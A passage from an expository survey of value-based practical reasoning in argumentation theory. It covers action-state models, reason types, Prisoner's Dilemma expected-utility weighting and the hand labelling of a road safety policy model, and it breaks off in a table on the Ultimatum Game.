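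Looking further ahead also gives him new arguments about the adventurous move. It may lead to a satisfying win, or to a loss he regrets because he could have had a draw. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say his choice depends on how he ranks the values and how confident he is of outplaying his opponent.

The ranking alone may not decide between the moves. Suppose he puts satisfaction first, followed by regret, excitement and time. The safe and adventurous moves each have an argument based on satisfaction, so the two arguments defeat each other. The danger of losing gives an argument against the adventurous move, but this argument is also based on satisfaction, so it and the argument for the move defeat each other too. The value-based framework therefore accepts either move, although the safe one offers the same prize without the danger. If he ranks regret first, the prospect of regret defeats the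 arguments for the adventurous move, and he plays safe.

### Eight effects on a proposition

To build arguments from later states, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list eight ways a joint action can affect a proposition φ. Four compare the current state with the next one, like the types of goal in *States, goals and values*, and the other four concern later states. In the table, φ is *contingent* if it is neither true from now on in every possible future nor false from now on in every possible future.

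| Effect | Now | After the joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain φ | True | True |
| Remove φ | True | False |
| Achieve φ | False | True |
| Avoid φ | False | False |
| Ensure φ | Contingent | True from then on |
| Prevent φ | Contingent | False from then on |
| Enable φ | False | False, but can become true in one more step |
| Risk losing φ | True | True, but can become false in one more step |

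One action can have several of these effects. If Ruth catches the train and Paul keeps to his plan, she both achieves *farewell* and ensures it, since nothing later can undo a goodbye. If she stays in Liverpool, she both avoids *farewell* and prevents it, because no transition out of q₃ leads to London.

"Ensure" has weaker variants, in which φ is certain to become true at some point but might not stay true. An agent can also look more than one extra step ahead by applying the last two effects repeatedly, for example by asking whether a move risks creating a risk.

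The published condition for "enable" is ambiguous. It requires φ to be true "in the next state" after the one the action reaches, but there may be several possible next states. If φ had to be true in all of them, the safe chess move would not enable a win, because the opponent might reply correctly. In their 2016 restatement, Atkinson and colleagues require only that φ *can* be realised from the state the action reaches. They add that φ must not be realisable from the current state. Without this condition, the man on the station platform would "enable" a visit to the buffet by reading his novel, since he could still go there afterwards.

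### Strong and weak reasons

Each effect can be a reason for or against taking part in a joint action. In the next table, the agent wants φ to be true for the sake of the value v. An N in the label marks a reason against taking part.

| Effect | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain φ | R1: promotes v | |
| Remove φ | | R2N: demotes v |
| Achieve φ | R3: promotes v | |
| Avoid φ | | R4N: fails to promote v |
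| Ensure φ, or ensure its opposite | R5: φ promotes v, perhaps later | R5N: the opposite demotes v |
| Prevent the opposite of φ, or prevent φ | R6: preventing the opposite promotes v | R6N: preventing φ fails to promote v |
| Enable φ | R7: the next move can promote v | |
| Risk losing φ | | R8N: the next move may demote v |
| None (the action matters in itself) | R9: promotes v | R9N: demotes v |

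PRAS covers only achieving, removing and the value of the action itself. The longer list gives Ruth a new argument against staying at home, because staying would prevent *farewell* and so fail to promote friendship.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard R4N and R6N as relatively weak, because the agent only forgoes a chance to promote v and does not demote it. R4N is also very common, since an agent with an unmet goal has an R4N reason against every joint action that leaves the goal unmet. R6N is more serious because the agent loses the chance for good, and they suggest using it only when the loss is immediate and permanent. They consider R8N perhaps the weakest of all, since the agent may still be able to avoid the harm on the next move, whereas the harm is inevitable when R5N applies.

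They suggest that such differences could settle conflicts between arguments that share a value, which a ranking of values cannot do. But the type of reason does not reliably indicate its strength. The chess player cannot choose to avoid losing once he has unbalanced the position, because the result also depends on how well his opponent plays. R7 has the same weakness as R8N, since a chance to promote a value may not lead to promoting it. A slight risk of death is a better reason not to do something than the certainty of missing a cup of tea, although the first is an R8N reason and the second an R4N reason.

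### A scheme with three premises

PRAS has no place for most of these reasons, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon replace it with a new practical reasoning scheme, NPR. With *q* as the current state, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- **NPR1, circumstances**: the propositions R are true in *q*.
- **NPR2, action**: the agent can perform the action α in *q*.
- **NPR3, promotion**: there is a joint action *j* in which the agent performs α, and performing *j* promotes v.
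- **Conclusion**: the agent should perform α, and so participate in *j*.

A separate argument supports each premise. To establish the first two, the agent does not need to know exactly which state it is in, whereas PRAS required a complete description of the starting state. For example, Ruth can establish NPR1 without knowing whether it is raining in London if she is in Liverpool with the fare in every state that might be the actual one.

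The goal no longer appears in the main scheme and belongs to the argument for NPR3. For R3, this argument has four premises: *j* leads to a state *q*′, φ is false in *q*, φ is true in *q*′, and δ(*q*, *q*′, v) is +. PRAS is then the special case of NPR in which the agent describes the starting state in full and uses R3. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon's formal statement of PRAS also accepts a plus from ε, which corresponds to R9.)

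They work out only the argument from R3 in detail and say that the other reasons can support NPR3 in the same way. This does not quite work for R7, because NPR3 requires *j* itself to promote v. The safe chess move does not promote satisfaction; only the opponent's later mistake does. To cover the case that motivated the new scheme, NPR3 would have to allow a joint action that makes it possible to promote v later.

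The new structure also sorts the old critical questions by how they attack NPR. A critic can *undermine* NPR by attacking one of its premises, for instance by denying that Ruth has the fare. Questions about the model or the current state become undermining attacks. A critic can *rebut* NPR by giving a reason not to take part in *j* or to do something else. Questions about the choice of action usually become rebuttals, and whether they succeed depends on how the audience ranks the values.

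CQ8, the objection that an action harms the value it is meant to serve, no longer needs two signs on one transition. The adventurous chess move can lead to a later transition marked plus for satisfaction or to a different one marked minus, so the player can argue from the first and a critic from the second. When an objection is based on the same value as the action, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat it as an attack on NPR3. But a move can promote a value now and put it at risk later, so showing the risk does not always prove NPR3 false.

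### Prohibitions that no preference can outrank

NPR also allows a third kind of attack, the *undercutter*, which accepts the premises of an argument but denies that they support its conclusion. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that an action might promote a value without giving the agent even a presumptive reason to perform it when the action is morally, legally or socially unacceptable.

The usual method treats respect for the moral law as one value among others. An agent who ranks money higher can then admit that a fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. If the wrongness of the fraud instead undercuts the argument for it, the agent's ranking makes no difference, because preferences cannot block an undercutting attack. To restore the argument, the agent would have to defeat the moral objection, for instance by showing that the deal was not a fraud.

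In the insulin case, the usual method lets someone who ranks life above property dismiss the objection that Hal would infringe Carla's property rights. If "taking it would be theft" is an undercutter, Hal needs an argument that taking it would not be wrong. He might say that theft to save a life is permissible, or that he will compensate her. But if the modeller writes the prohibition and forgets the exception, Hal has no argument for saving his own life.

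Atkinson and Bench-Capon question whether it is always, or even ever, desirable for such considerations to override preferences, and they recommend undercutters only where agents must reason within inviolable constraints. Atkinson and colleagues later describe undercutters as a way to make every audience rank some values above the rest, which value-based frameworks already do for truth. They expect many applications to have no such values.

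However, if every audience must rank a value first, no other value can defeat an argument for an action that promotes it. If that value is honesty, people may have to confess to things that nobody asked about. An undercutter, by contrast, can stop an agent from lying without giving the agent a reason to say anything.

### Futures on a station platform

Bench-Capon and Atkinson had already looked beyond the next state in their 2009 action-state semantics. Their model includes time, so they can define a *future* as a sequence of steps starting now, each consisting of a state, a joint action and the resulting state. A future is a *v-future* if its last step promotes the value v, through either the action or the resulting state.

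Steps before the last do not matter to this definition. A future in which a man misses one train and then catches another would be a v-future for punctuality. So would a future that ends when he catches the first train. If that future continues with an hour on the train that does nothing for punctuality, the longer sequence is not a v-future, although its first part is. The definition therefore identifies a moment at which an agent can promote a value, but does not evaluate the whole sequence.

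Bench-Capon and Atkinson use futures to justify present actions. They use Walton's other scheme for practical reasoning, which requires the action to be necessary for the goal. Belonging to a successful plan is not enough, because a plan may contain irrelevant steps. For example, someone who makes tea, books a ticket and goes to the theatre did not make the tea in order to see the play. The justification is instead that an agent should do A because otherwise it will not achieve G, which would promote v, or because otherwise it will not be able to do a later action B, which would promote v.

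In the strict version, every future that achieves the goal and promotes the value must begin with A. This is too demanding even for the theatre ticket, because the agent can usually buy it tomorrow. In the relaxed version, A only has to occur at some point in every such future.

A man waiting on a station platform can go to the buffet and have a drink, which takes two units of time. Every other action takes one. Suppose he has gone to the buffet and no train has come. If he walks back and there is still no train, the walk promotes no value. But every future in which he catches a train includes the walk, so he has an argument for returning. If he expects no train until time 3, he can also answer the objection that going to the buffet will make him miss the train, because he will be back by then.

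Another of their arguments is harder to justify. They say the man should go to the buffet now, because the train may come and he might not get another chance. The argument does not meet the strict condition, since in some futures he reads first and has his drink later. It meets the relaxed condition only trivially, because every future that ends with a visit to the buffet contains a visit to the buffet. The argument is persuasive because the opportunity may disappear, but neither condition includes that possibility.

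The necessity schemes would not help the chess player either. He can win after the safe move or after the adventurous one, so neither is necessary for winning. He can use R7 to argue for the safe move because it requires only that the move make a win possible.

### Plans for a robot on an errand

Luo and colleagues evaluate complete plans instead of the next action. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions that achieves the agent's goal. In their value-based transition systems, a single agent acts and each action has one definite result. Each label is attached to a start state, an action and an end state, so two actions that link the same states can have different labels.

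They use modal logic, which here can express statements such as "after the agent does α, φ is true", to check what each plan achieves. A plan promotes a value if at least one of its actions promotes it, and demotes a value if at least one demotes it, so a plan can both promote and demote the same value.

In one example, a robot has to buy medicine at a pharmacy. It can take a shortcut through the neighbour's garden, or take the normal path and then cross the road with or without the crosswalk. After the crosswalk, it has to step into water, which is bad for a robot.

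| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | None | Privacy |
| Path, then cross without the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| Path, then crosswalk and water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

Each promoted value gives an argument for the plan, and each demoted value gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. The robot ranks safety first, then its own good condition, then privacy. The argument that the crosswalk is safe defeats both the argument against getting wet and the argument for crossing elsewhere, so the robot uses the crosswalk and gets wet.

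Luo and colleagues adopt this method to avoid "lifting" a ranking of values into a ranking of plans. They observe that no method of lifting is ultimately "correct". But their own procedure also turns a ranking of values into a choice of plan. If there are no ties, it discards every plan that promotes nothing and every plan whose most important loss outranks its most important gain, then chooses the remaining plan with the most important gain. A plan's other labels don't affect the choice.

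This rule can leave the robot with no action it can choose. Suppose it ranks good condition first, then safety, then privacy. The complaint about water now defeats both arguments for the crosswalk, and the danger of crossing elsewhere defeats the argument for crossing there. The garden option demotes only privacy, the robot's lowest-ranked value, but the robot cannot choose it because it promotes nothing. The robot therefore stays at home, even though its goal was to get the medicine.

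Luo and colleagues' method can select a plan that demotes the most important value, though they also claim that it never does. Suppose that value is safety, and the only plan uses one crosswalk and then crosses three roads dangerously. The crosswalk gives one argument for the plan, and the three dangerous crossings together give one argument against it, just as a single dangerous crossing would. The two arguments defeat each other. Under the permissive way of accepting arguments, which allows either side of such a conflict, the plan counts as optimal.

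### Preferences over whole executions

In *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* (2013), Oren also reasons about sequences, but starts from goals and norms and leaves values to future work. He uses an AATS with several agents and treats each infinite path through it as a possible execution of the whole system. An achievement goal requires something to happen on a path before a deadline. An agent prefers any path that meets its goal to any path that does not.

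Oren also treats a norm as a preference, held by the norm's *creditor*, the person or group who wants others to obey it. The creditor prefers paths on which nobody violates the norm. A permission is an exception to an obligation, so an agent who has permission not to do something can leave it undone without violating the obligation. Because norms are preferences, they are soft constraints in Oren's system, and an important enough goal can justify breaking one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's undercutters would not allow this.

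Each path has an argument in its favour, and all these arguments attack each other because the agents can follow only one path. Goals and norms provide arguments that one path is better than another. Oren uses a framework by Sanjay Modgil in which an argument can attack an attack, so a reason to prefer path 1 to path 2 cancels the attack of the argument for path 2 on the argument for path 1.

In his example, a woman can go to work or visit her sick mother in hospital, and her manager can fire her or keep her on. She wants to see her mother and to keep her job. The manager wants the work done and is obliged not to fire her unless she misses work.

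| Path | Woman | Manager | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Keeps her on | Work done, job kept |
| 2 | Visits her mother | Keeps her on | Mother visited, job kept |
| 3 | Works | Fires her | Work done |
| 4 | Visits her mother | Fires her | Mother visited |

At first, the framework leaves several paths acceptable, including paths 1 and 2, which shows that the preferences are incomplete. If the woman prefers visiting her mother to keeping her job, only path 2 remains. Oren calls this result odd because she misses work without consequences. The result arises because the manager has permission to fire her but no stated wish to do so. When Oren gives the manager the goal of keeping her if she works and firing her if she does not, her visit leads to path 4.

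Oren's method makes clear what information is missing, but he notes that the number of arguments can grow exponentially, so the method is practical only for small models. With four joint actions available at each step, three steps give 64 paths and 2,016 pairs of competing arguments. He also declines to say that a path with fewer violations is better, because the length of a violation might matter too.

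### Combining the labels on a path

The two methods that use value labels give different results for how a sequence of transitions affects a value. The table shows the labels for one value along four short paths.

| Labels in order | Is the path a v-future (2009)? | Luo: argument for? | Luo: argument against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, = | No | Yes | No |
| +, – | No | Yes | Yes |
| –, + | Yes | Yes | Yes |
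| –, –, + | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Signs alone are not enough to determine whether a sequence of transitions promotes or demotes a value overall. Suppose two workers' incomes both rise from 80 to 90, and then one falls to 85 and the other to 70. Both paths have the labels + and –, but the first worker gains overall and the second loses.

A modeller could look up the net effect directly, because δ also labels pairs of states that no single joint action links. It gives a plus for the move from 80 to 85 and a minus for the move from 80 to 70. This works for money but not for the eastbound train's Progress, because a full lap gets the same label as not moving. The lookup also leaves out everything that ε records, such as the pleasure of a day's fishing.

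Even when the net effect on each value is clear, an agent may care about timing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave open whether it is better to achieve a goal now or to take longer and make it permanent. The signs also don't specify how much of one value should compensate for a loss of another. Shams, De Vos and colleagues compare plans by adding up the utility of the goals each plan achieves and subtracting the utility lost by violating norms. They can always compare two plans this way because they assume that goals and violations share a common scale.

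Some comparisons need much weaker assumptions. If every value is an amount and only the final amounts matter, a path with some pluses and no minuses is better than a path with some minuses and no pluses. The chess player cannot use this rule to justify the safe move, because even his safest route to a win begins by wasting time.

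## Outcomes that depend on other agents

Ruth chooses her own action but not Paul's, just as a chess player chooses his own move but not his opponent's reply. Her argument for catching the train is based on the transition from q₀ to q₁, which also requires Paul to keep to his plan. She can make this argument under PRAS even if Paul may leave early, because PRAS requires only that some joint action containing her action is labelled with a plus.

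### Will the others do their part?

When Atkinson and Bench-Capon based PRAS on joint actions in 2007, they added CQ17 to the sixteen critical questions they already had. It asks whether the other agents are sure to do their part. Suppose agent *i* argues for the joint action jₙ in the state qₓ. A critic can use CQ17 if there is a joint action jₘ that meets three conditions:

- agent *i* performs the same action in jₙ and jₘ
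- jₙ ≠ jₘ
- τ(qₓ, jₙ) ≠ τ(qₓ, jₘ)

A critic of Ruth's argument can point to ⟨*train*, *early*⟩. CQ17 does not apply to staying at home, because Ruth then reaches q₃ whatever Paul does.

The conditions compare states rather than the value labels on transitions, so a critic can satisfy them without damaging the argument. In the road safety model, if the government introduces cameras and motorists slow down, deaths may or may not fall. The two outcomes are different states, but both transitions promote compliance. The conditions also leave out how likely the other joint action is.

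### The older way of answering

Before 2016, Atkinson and Bench-Capon dealt with other agents in four steps:

1. Choose a transition with attractive labels.
2. Argue for the agent's own part in it.
3. Consider objections that the other agents may act differently and so cause a different transition.
4. Answer each objection, either by accepting the labels on that other transition or by arguing that the others will not act that way.

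Ruth can give the first kind of answer by consulting her own values. Perhaps she cares enough about friendship to risk wasting the fare. To give the second kind, she has to show that Paul will keep to his plan. In this framework, that means building an argument for Paul from his own AATS+V and showing that it survives his ranking of values. She therefore needs to know how he sees the situation, what he thinks his actions will do, what he cares about, and perhaps what he expects her to do. If other people can affect the result, she has to do the same for each of them.

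In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, the 2018 journal version of their solution, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain why such assumptions are hard to justify. An agent may know nothing about the others, and agents that assume everyone else is like them tend to do badly. Economic experiments show that behaviour varies widely both between and within cultures, so even a person's background is a poor guide to how they will act. Their framework also accepts that rational people can rank values differently, so it is awkward to rely on a guess about someone else's ranking.

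### Arguing from all the responses

In 2016 Atkinson and Bench-Capon proposed arguing for the agent's own action instead of for a joint action. The agent collects every available joint action in which it performs α, and looks at the labels on all the resulting transitions. For a value v, there are three possibilities:

- α is **certain to promote** v if every transition in the set has a plus for v.
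- α **can promote** v if at least one has a plus.
- α **cannot promote** v if none has a plus.

Demotion works in the same way. Catching the train is certain to demote Ruth's wealth but can promote friendship, which staying at home cannot do. These statements are true whatever Paul values, and Ruth can use each in an argument. If she has some idea of what Paul will do, she can replace "can" with "is likely to" or "may possibly".

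She can also attach a probability to each label. If Paul keeps to his plan with probability 0.9, catching the train promotes friendship with probability 0.9 and demotes wealth with probability 1.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with labels

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defection is the *dominant* choice for a player who cares only about his own payoff, because it gives him more whatever the other player does. Yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and in experiments people do not always defect.

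To account for this, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give each player three values:

- **Money (M1 and M2)**: a payoff above 1 promotes it, and a payoff below 1 demotes it. They use 1 as the baseline because a player can guarantee that much by defecting.
- **Guilt (G1 and G2)**: defecting against a cooperator demotes it.
- **Self-esteem (S1 and S2)**: cooperating with a defector demotes it, because the player may feel he should have known better.

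As with regret in the chess example, a minus for guilt means that the player feels guilty.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Promoted | Demoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | M1, M2 | None |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | M2 | M1, S1, G2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | M1 | M2, S2, G1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | None | None |

Let *p* be the probability that player 2 cooperates. We can use the same *p* for both of player 1's options if his choice has no bearing on hers. The labels then give these probabilities:

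| Value | Cooperating promotes | Cooperating demotes | Defecting promotes | Defecting demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | *p* | 1 – *p* | *p* | 0 |
| M2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *p* |
| G1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *p* |
| S1 | 0 | 1 – *p* | 0 | 0 |
| G2 | 0 | 1 – *p* | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *p* |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive four arguments from these labels. Player 1 should cooperate, because this is certain to promote the other player's money. He should not cooperate, because he might lose money and self-esteem, and the other player might feel guilty. He should defect, because this might promote his own money. He should not defect, because the other player might lose money and self-esteem, and Player 1 might feel guilty. The labels also support a fifth argument, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave out, that cooperating might promote Player 1's own money.

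This fifth argument matters if player 1 ranks his own money first. He then has one argument for cooperating, one against it and one for defecting, all based on M1. The argument for cooperating defeats the other two and is defeated by them, and no argument based on a lower-ranked value can break the tie. Either choice is therefore acceptable in the value-based framework, whether *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, because the framework compares values, not probabilities.

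### Why five counts the same as three

The probabilities cannot fully fix this, because payoffs of 3 and 5 both count as promoting money. If player 1 is sure that the other player will cooperate, both of his options are certain to promote M1, so the money labels give him no reason to defect, even though defecting would pay him 2 more.

When he is less sure, the money labels do favour defection, because only cooperation can demote M1. The chance of that demotion is 1 – *p*, so this reason weakens as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate. But the actual advantage of defecting grows, because it is 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, or 1 + *p* on average.

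The signs also hide each player's incentive to defect when both cooperate. Switching to defection would gain a player more money but wouldn't improve their money label, so mutual cooperation looks stable even for players who care only about their own money.

A different baseline would only change which payoffs share a label, because there are four payoffs and only three signs. With a baseline of 3, a payoff of 5 would get a plus and 3 an equals sign, but 1 and 0 would both get a minus.

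If an agent wants as much of a value as possible, *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) lets a critic object that another action would promote the value "to a greater extent". Player 1 could use this objection to defend defection, but a program can't find it from the signs alone. It has to compare the amounts of money in the two end states.

### Weights and expected utility

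To compare the options, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others* lists amounts beside the values in the table of labels. Mutual cooperation promotes M1 by 2, for example, and defecting against a cooperator promotes it by 4. Each amount is the payoff minus the baseline of 1. The player also weights each value by its worth in units of one chosen value, here M1.

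The utility of a joint action is the sum, over all the values, of the amount multiplied by the weight. The expected utility of a player's own action is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each response. If M2 has a weight of *w* and the other values have none, the results for player 1 are:

EU(cooperate) = *p*(2 + 2*w*) + (1 – *p*)(4*w* – 1)

EU(defect) = *p*(4 – *w*)

The table gives the results for several sets of weights. The first three are the authors' examples, and the last is an additional one.

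| Weights | EU(cooperate) | EU(defect) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 = 1 | 3*p* – 1 | 4*p* | Defect |
| M1 = 1, M2 = 0.5 | 1 + 2*p* | 3.5*p* | Cooperate if *p* < 0.67 |
| M1 = 1, M2 = 0.5, G1 = 1 | 1 + 2*p* | 2.5*p* | Cooperate |
| M1 = 1, G1 = 3 | 3*p* – 1 | *p* | Cooperate if *p* > 0.5 |

The first row shows that a player who cares only about his own money should defect at every probability, a conclusion that was lost when only the signs were used.

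The second row implies, strangely, that a player who cares about the other's money should cooperate when the other will probably defect. Cooperating with a defector costs him 1 and gives the other player 4, while cooperating with a cooperator costs him 2 and gives the other player only 3. With M2 at half weight, only cooperating with a defector is worthwhile. In the experiments that Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite, by contrast, people often reward cooperation and punish its absence. The last row, where the player strongly dislikes guilt, comes closer to that pattern.

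For other weights on M2, with no weight on guilt or self-esteem, cooperation is better when:

*p* < (4*w* – 1) / (1 + *w*)

Apart from ties at the limits, defection is therefore better at every probability if *w* is at most 0.25, and cooperation is if *w* is at least 0.67. Between these weights the choice depends on *p*. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon give 0.2 as the highest weight at which defection always wins, but in their own sample dialogue the speaker for defection claims that it also wins at 0.25, which agrees with the formula.)

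### Why keep the values separate?

A sceptic might ask why the model needs values at all if its weights reduce everything to one number. A game theorist could include guilt and concern for others in the payoffs from the start and reach the same choice.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon answer that the rules of a game fix its payoffs, but a payoff's worth depends on the player and can change through argument or evidence. If the model shows the values and weights, a critic can challenge one of them without rejecting the whole calculation. The critic can ask whether a value is relevant, whether the player has left one out, or whether a weight is too high or low.

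In their sample dialogue, one speaker recommends defection, counting only M1. The other replies that the opponent's payoff should count for something, and that with M2 weighted at 0.5, cooperation is better when *p* is below 0.67. The first speaker can deny that M2 matters, suggest a lower weight or argue that the opponent will probably cooperate. He can also add self-esteem, which makes defection better again if it is weighted at 1. A bare utility would show that the speakers disagreed, but not on which of these points.

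They distinguish three kinds of argument from expected utility. The strongest is that an action is better than the alternatives at every probability. Another is that it is better within a range of probabilities, which a critic can attack by arguing that the true probability lies outside the range. The weakest is that its expected utility is always positive. With M2 at 0.5, the expected utility of cooperation is always positive, even when defection would be better, so the argument shows only that cooperating does no harm compared with mutual defection.

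These arguments often hold for a range of weights. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a group can therefore agree on an action without agreeing on exact weights or probabilities. If one member gives M2 a weight of 0.7 and another 0.9, both should cooperate.

The 2016 method loses an advantage that Atkinson and Bench-Capon claimed for value-based argument in 2008, which was that it didn't require weights. In the Dictator Game, one person decides how to share some money and the other has no say. Atkinson and Bench-Capon could infer part of the person's ranking of values from the choice alone. Someone who keeps everything must prefer his own money to the other person's money, to equality, to the pleasure of giving and to not looking mean. In the 2016 method, the player has to supply numerical weights before the calculation can begin. The game also gives no amounts for guilt and self-esteem,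 so a player's weight has to express both how bad the feeling is and how much it matters.

### What the player still has to assume

Atkinson and Bench-Capon claim that the new method needs no assumptions about what other agents believe or prefer. This is true when the player's own values are enough to show that one action is better at every probability. When the choice depends on *p*, the player's reasons for expecting a high or low *p* probably come from knowledge of the other person. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also observe that such knowledge can affect the weights. If the other player is a relative, she may be more likely to cooperate, but player 1 may also care more about her money.

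The labels also depend on assumptions. The argument that cooperating risks demoting G2 holds only if the other player feels guilty about defecting against a cooperator. Player 1 can give G2 a weight of zero, but if he cares about her feelings, he has to guess what they are.

If *n* agents have *m* actions each, there are *mⁿ* joint actions, so the number grows quickly as agents are added. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reduce the work by grouping the joint actions in which the agent does the same thing and reaches the same state. For instance, if a majority vote decides the result, it does not matter who is in the majority.

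This grouping is safe only if the label does not depend on what the others did, but Ruth's label for staying at home may depend on whether Paul kept to his plan. The 2018 version can record this difference because it adds the joint action to the valuation function, δ : Q × Q × J × V → {+, –, =}. Ruth can then label her two ways of reaching q₃ differently for friendship, but grouping them would discard the difference.

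Even after grouping, an action may have more than two possible outcomes, and the agent may not know the probability of each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then assume that if the agent doesn't get the outcome it wants, it gets the worst one. With j₀ as the desired joint action, j_w as the worst one and *u* as utility, the formula is:

EU(α) = *u*(j₀) · prob(j₀) + *u*(j_w) · (1 – prob(j₀))

This gives a lower bound on the true expected utility, which they describe as safe. But comparing lower bounds can favour the wrong action. Suppose an action has a utility of 10 with probability 0.5, 9 with probability 0.49 and –10 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 9.31, but its lower bound is 0, so an agent using the bound would prefer an action that always yields a utility of 2.

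## Errors and limits in labelling by hand

Expected utilities are no more reliable than the labels used to calculate them, and in every model so far a person wrote either the labels or the rules that produce them. The road safety model shows how modellers do this work, because its developers published several intermediate versions.

### Four versions of a road safety policy

In *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* (2011), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues imagined a government that asks the public how to reduce road deaths and builds a model from the replies. The modeller first chooses the propositions, which fix the possible states, and then the agents, their actions and the values. Finally, the modeller fills in a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each joint action. Each cell gives the next state and the values promoted and demoted, unless the joint action is impossible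 in that state. To fill in a cell, the modeller needs a theory of what causes what and another of what promotes each value.

The first reply says only that speed cameras would save lives. The modellers had to supply the missing steps: cameras make motorists slow down, slower driving causes fewer accidents, and fewer accidents mean fewer deaths. They revised the model in response to further replies.

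| Version | Replies | What the modellers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cameras will save lives | Speeding and deaths as propositions, life as a value |
| 2 | Slower driving may not reduce deaths, but obeying the law matters anyway | Nature as an agent, compliance as a value |
| 3 | Cameras cost money, and education would work better | Education as an action, budget as a value |
| 4 | Cameras intrude on privacy | Intrusion as a proposition, freedom as a value |

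In version 3, no move from the initial state that involves cameras has a minus, so someone who cared only about privacy could find no objection to those moves in the model. In version 4, every such move has a minus for freedom.

Version 4's printed matrix also contains a slip. Under the modellers' rule, a move gets a minus for freedom only if it starts without an intrusion and ends with one. If the government installs cameras and motorists keep speeding, the matrix gives the move this minus but returns the model to the initial state, in which there is no intrusion. In the article's list of arguments, the same move leads to a different state, with cameras and an intrusion, which agrees with the rule.

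The article also wrongly claims that a government that ranks freedom first, followed by budget, life and compliance, would educate motorists. It would do nothing, like the earlier government that put both freedom and budget above life.

### Counting the labels

The road safety model is small, but a model with ten propositions can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Two agents with four actions each have 4² = 16 joint actions, so there are up to 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 transitions. With five values, the modeller may need 16,384 × 5 = 81,920 labels. At ten seconds a label, that would take about 228 hours.

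An eleventh proposition would double the number of labels, and a third agent with four actions would quadruple it. A sixth value would add only 16,384 labels. Atkinson and colleagues therefore advise modellers to include a proposition only if it is definitely relevant, and to limit the number of agents and actions.

Version 4 has three propositions, which give eight states, and it has twelve possible joint actions and four values. This would allow 8 × 12 × 4 = 384 labels. The modellers print 24, half of them neutral. They admit only six joint actions and show only transitions from the initial state, since everyone agrees that it is the current one.

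Such savings can exclude possibilities that matter:

- **Excluding joint actions.** One rule says that motorists will not slow down if the government does nothing. The model therefore cannot represent motorists who slow down because fuel has become expensive.
- **Preconditions.** In version 1, the government cannot switch off the cameras once speeds have fallen. Nobody can use the model to argue that it should.
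- **Excluding states.** Version 1 rules out a state in which motorists obey the limits and deaths remain high. The critics behind version 2 think that this could happen, so the modellers had to restore the state. (The article names the wrong state here, one with speeding and few deaths, which version 1 already allowed.)

Excluding states is safer when logic rules them out. In the tunnel example, six propositions describe where the two trains are. These allow 64 combinations, but only nine are possible states because each train must be in exactly one place at a time.

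Rules like those in Δ can also replace thousands of separate entries, but a mistaken rule affects every transition it covers. In the road safety model, one rule says that education always reduces deaths. It comes from a reply by supporters of education, and no other reply disputes it. Critics of cameras disputed the link between speed and deaths, so the model includes some transitions where cameras are introduced and deaths stay high, but none where this happens with education. Atkinson and colleagues observe that the argument for education as a way to save lives is the only one immune to objections about what motorists and Nature will do. That immunity comes from the rule, for which the article offers no evidence.

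### One proposition for each value

In *Practical reasoning using values*, Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019) keep their example small by starting from the values. A policy-maker in a farming region cares about economic development, environmental protection and workers' well-being. Each value has one yes-or-no index: whether farmers' income is high enough, whether water quality is good and whether employees' salaries are high. The three indexes give eight states. The policy-maker can subsidise fertiliser, control its use or modernise irrigation, and each arrow in the diagram shows an action and the values it promotes.

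Using a yes-or-no index for a value makes labelling almost automatic, because an action promotes the value if it changes the index from no to yes. But an index can hide changes in the things it combines. The well-being index combines salaries with housing, transport, education and consumer prices, so a policy that raises pay but makes housing worse may leave it unchanged.

The example starts with all three indexes at "no", the worst value, so no action can demote anything in that state. Teze and colleagues mention the fear that policies such as subsidising fertiliser will cause an ecological disaster, but if the water is already bad, further pollution does not change the index.

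The road safety model has the same weakness. Atkinson and colleagues imagine a critic who proposes abolishing speed limits, and say this would promote compliance and demote nothing. Road deaths are already excessive in the initial state, so even if they doubled, the transition would not be labelled as demoting life.

### Auditing the Ultimatum Game

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2016 model of the Ultimatum Game is small enough to check label by label. The proposer offers to share some money, and if the respondent refuses, both get nothing. The model has six values:

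- **Proposer's money (M1)**: acceptance promotes it, more so if the offer is small, and rejection demotes it.
- **Respondent's money (M2)**: acceptance promotes it, more so if the offer is large.
- **Generosity (G)**: the proposer promotes it by giving away a reasonable amount.
- **Equality (E)**: an outcome in which both receive the same amount promotes it.
- **Proposer's contentment (C1)**: acceptance of a low offer promotes it. Rejection of a low offer demotes it, because the proposer should have offered more. Rejection of a good offer also demotes it, because the respondent seems unreasonable.
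- **Respondent's contentment (C2)**: accepting a good offer promotes it, and accepting a low one demotes it.

The first four columns below follow the 2016 table, and the last shows what the definitions would add.

| Offer | Response | Promoted | Demoted | Missing under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Accept | M1, M2, G, C2 | E | None |
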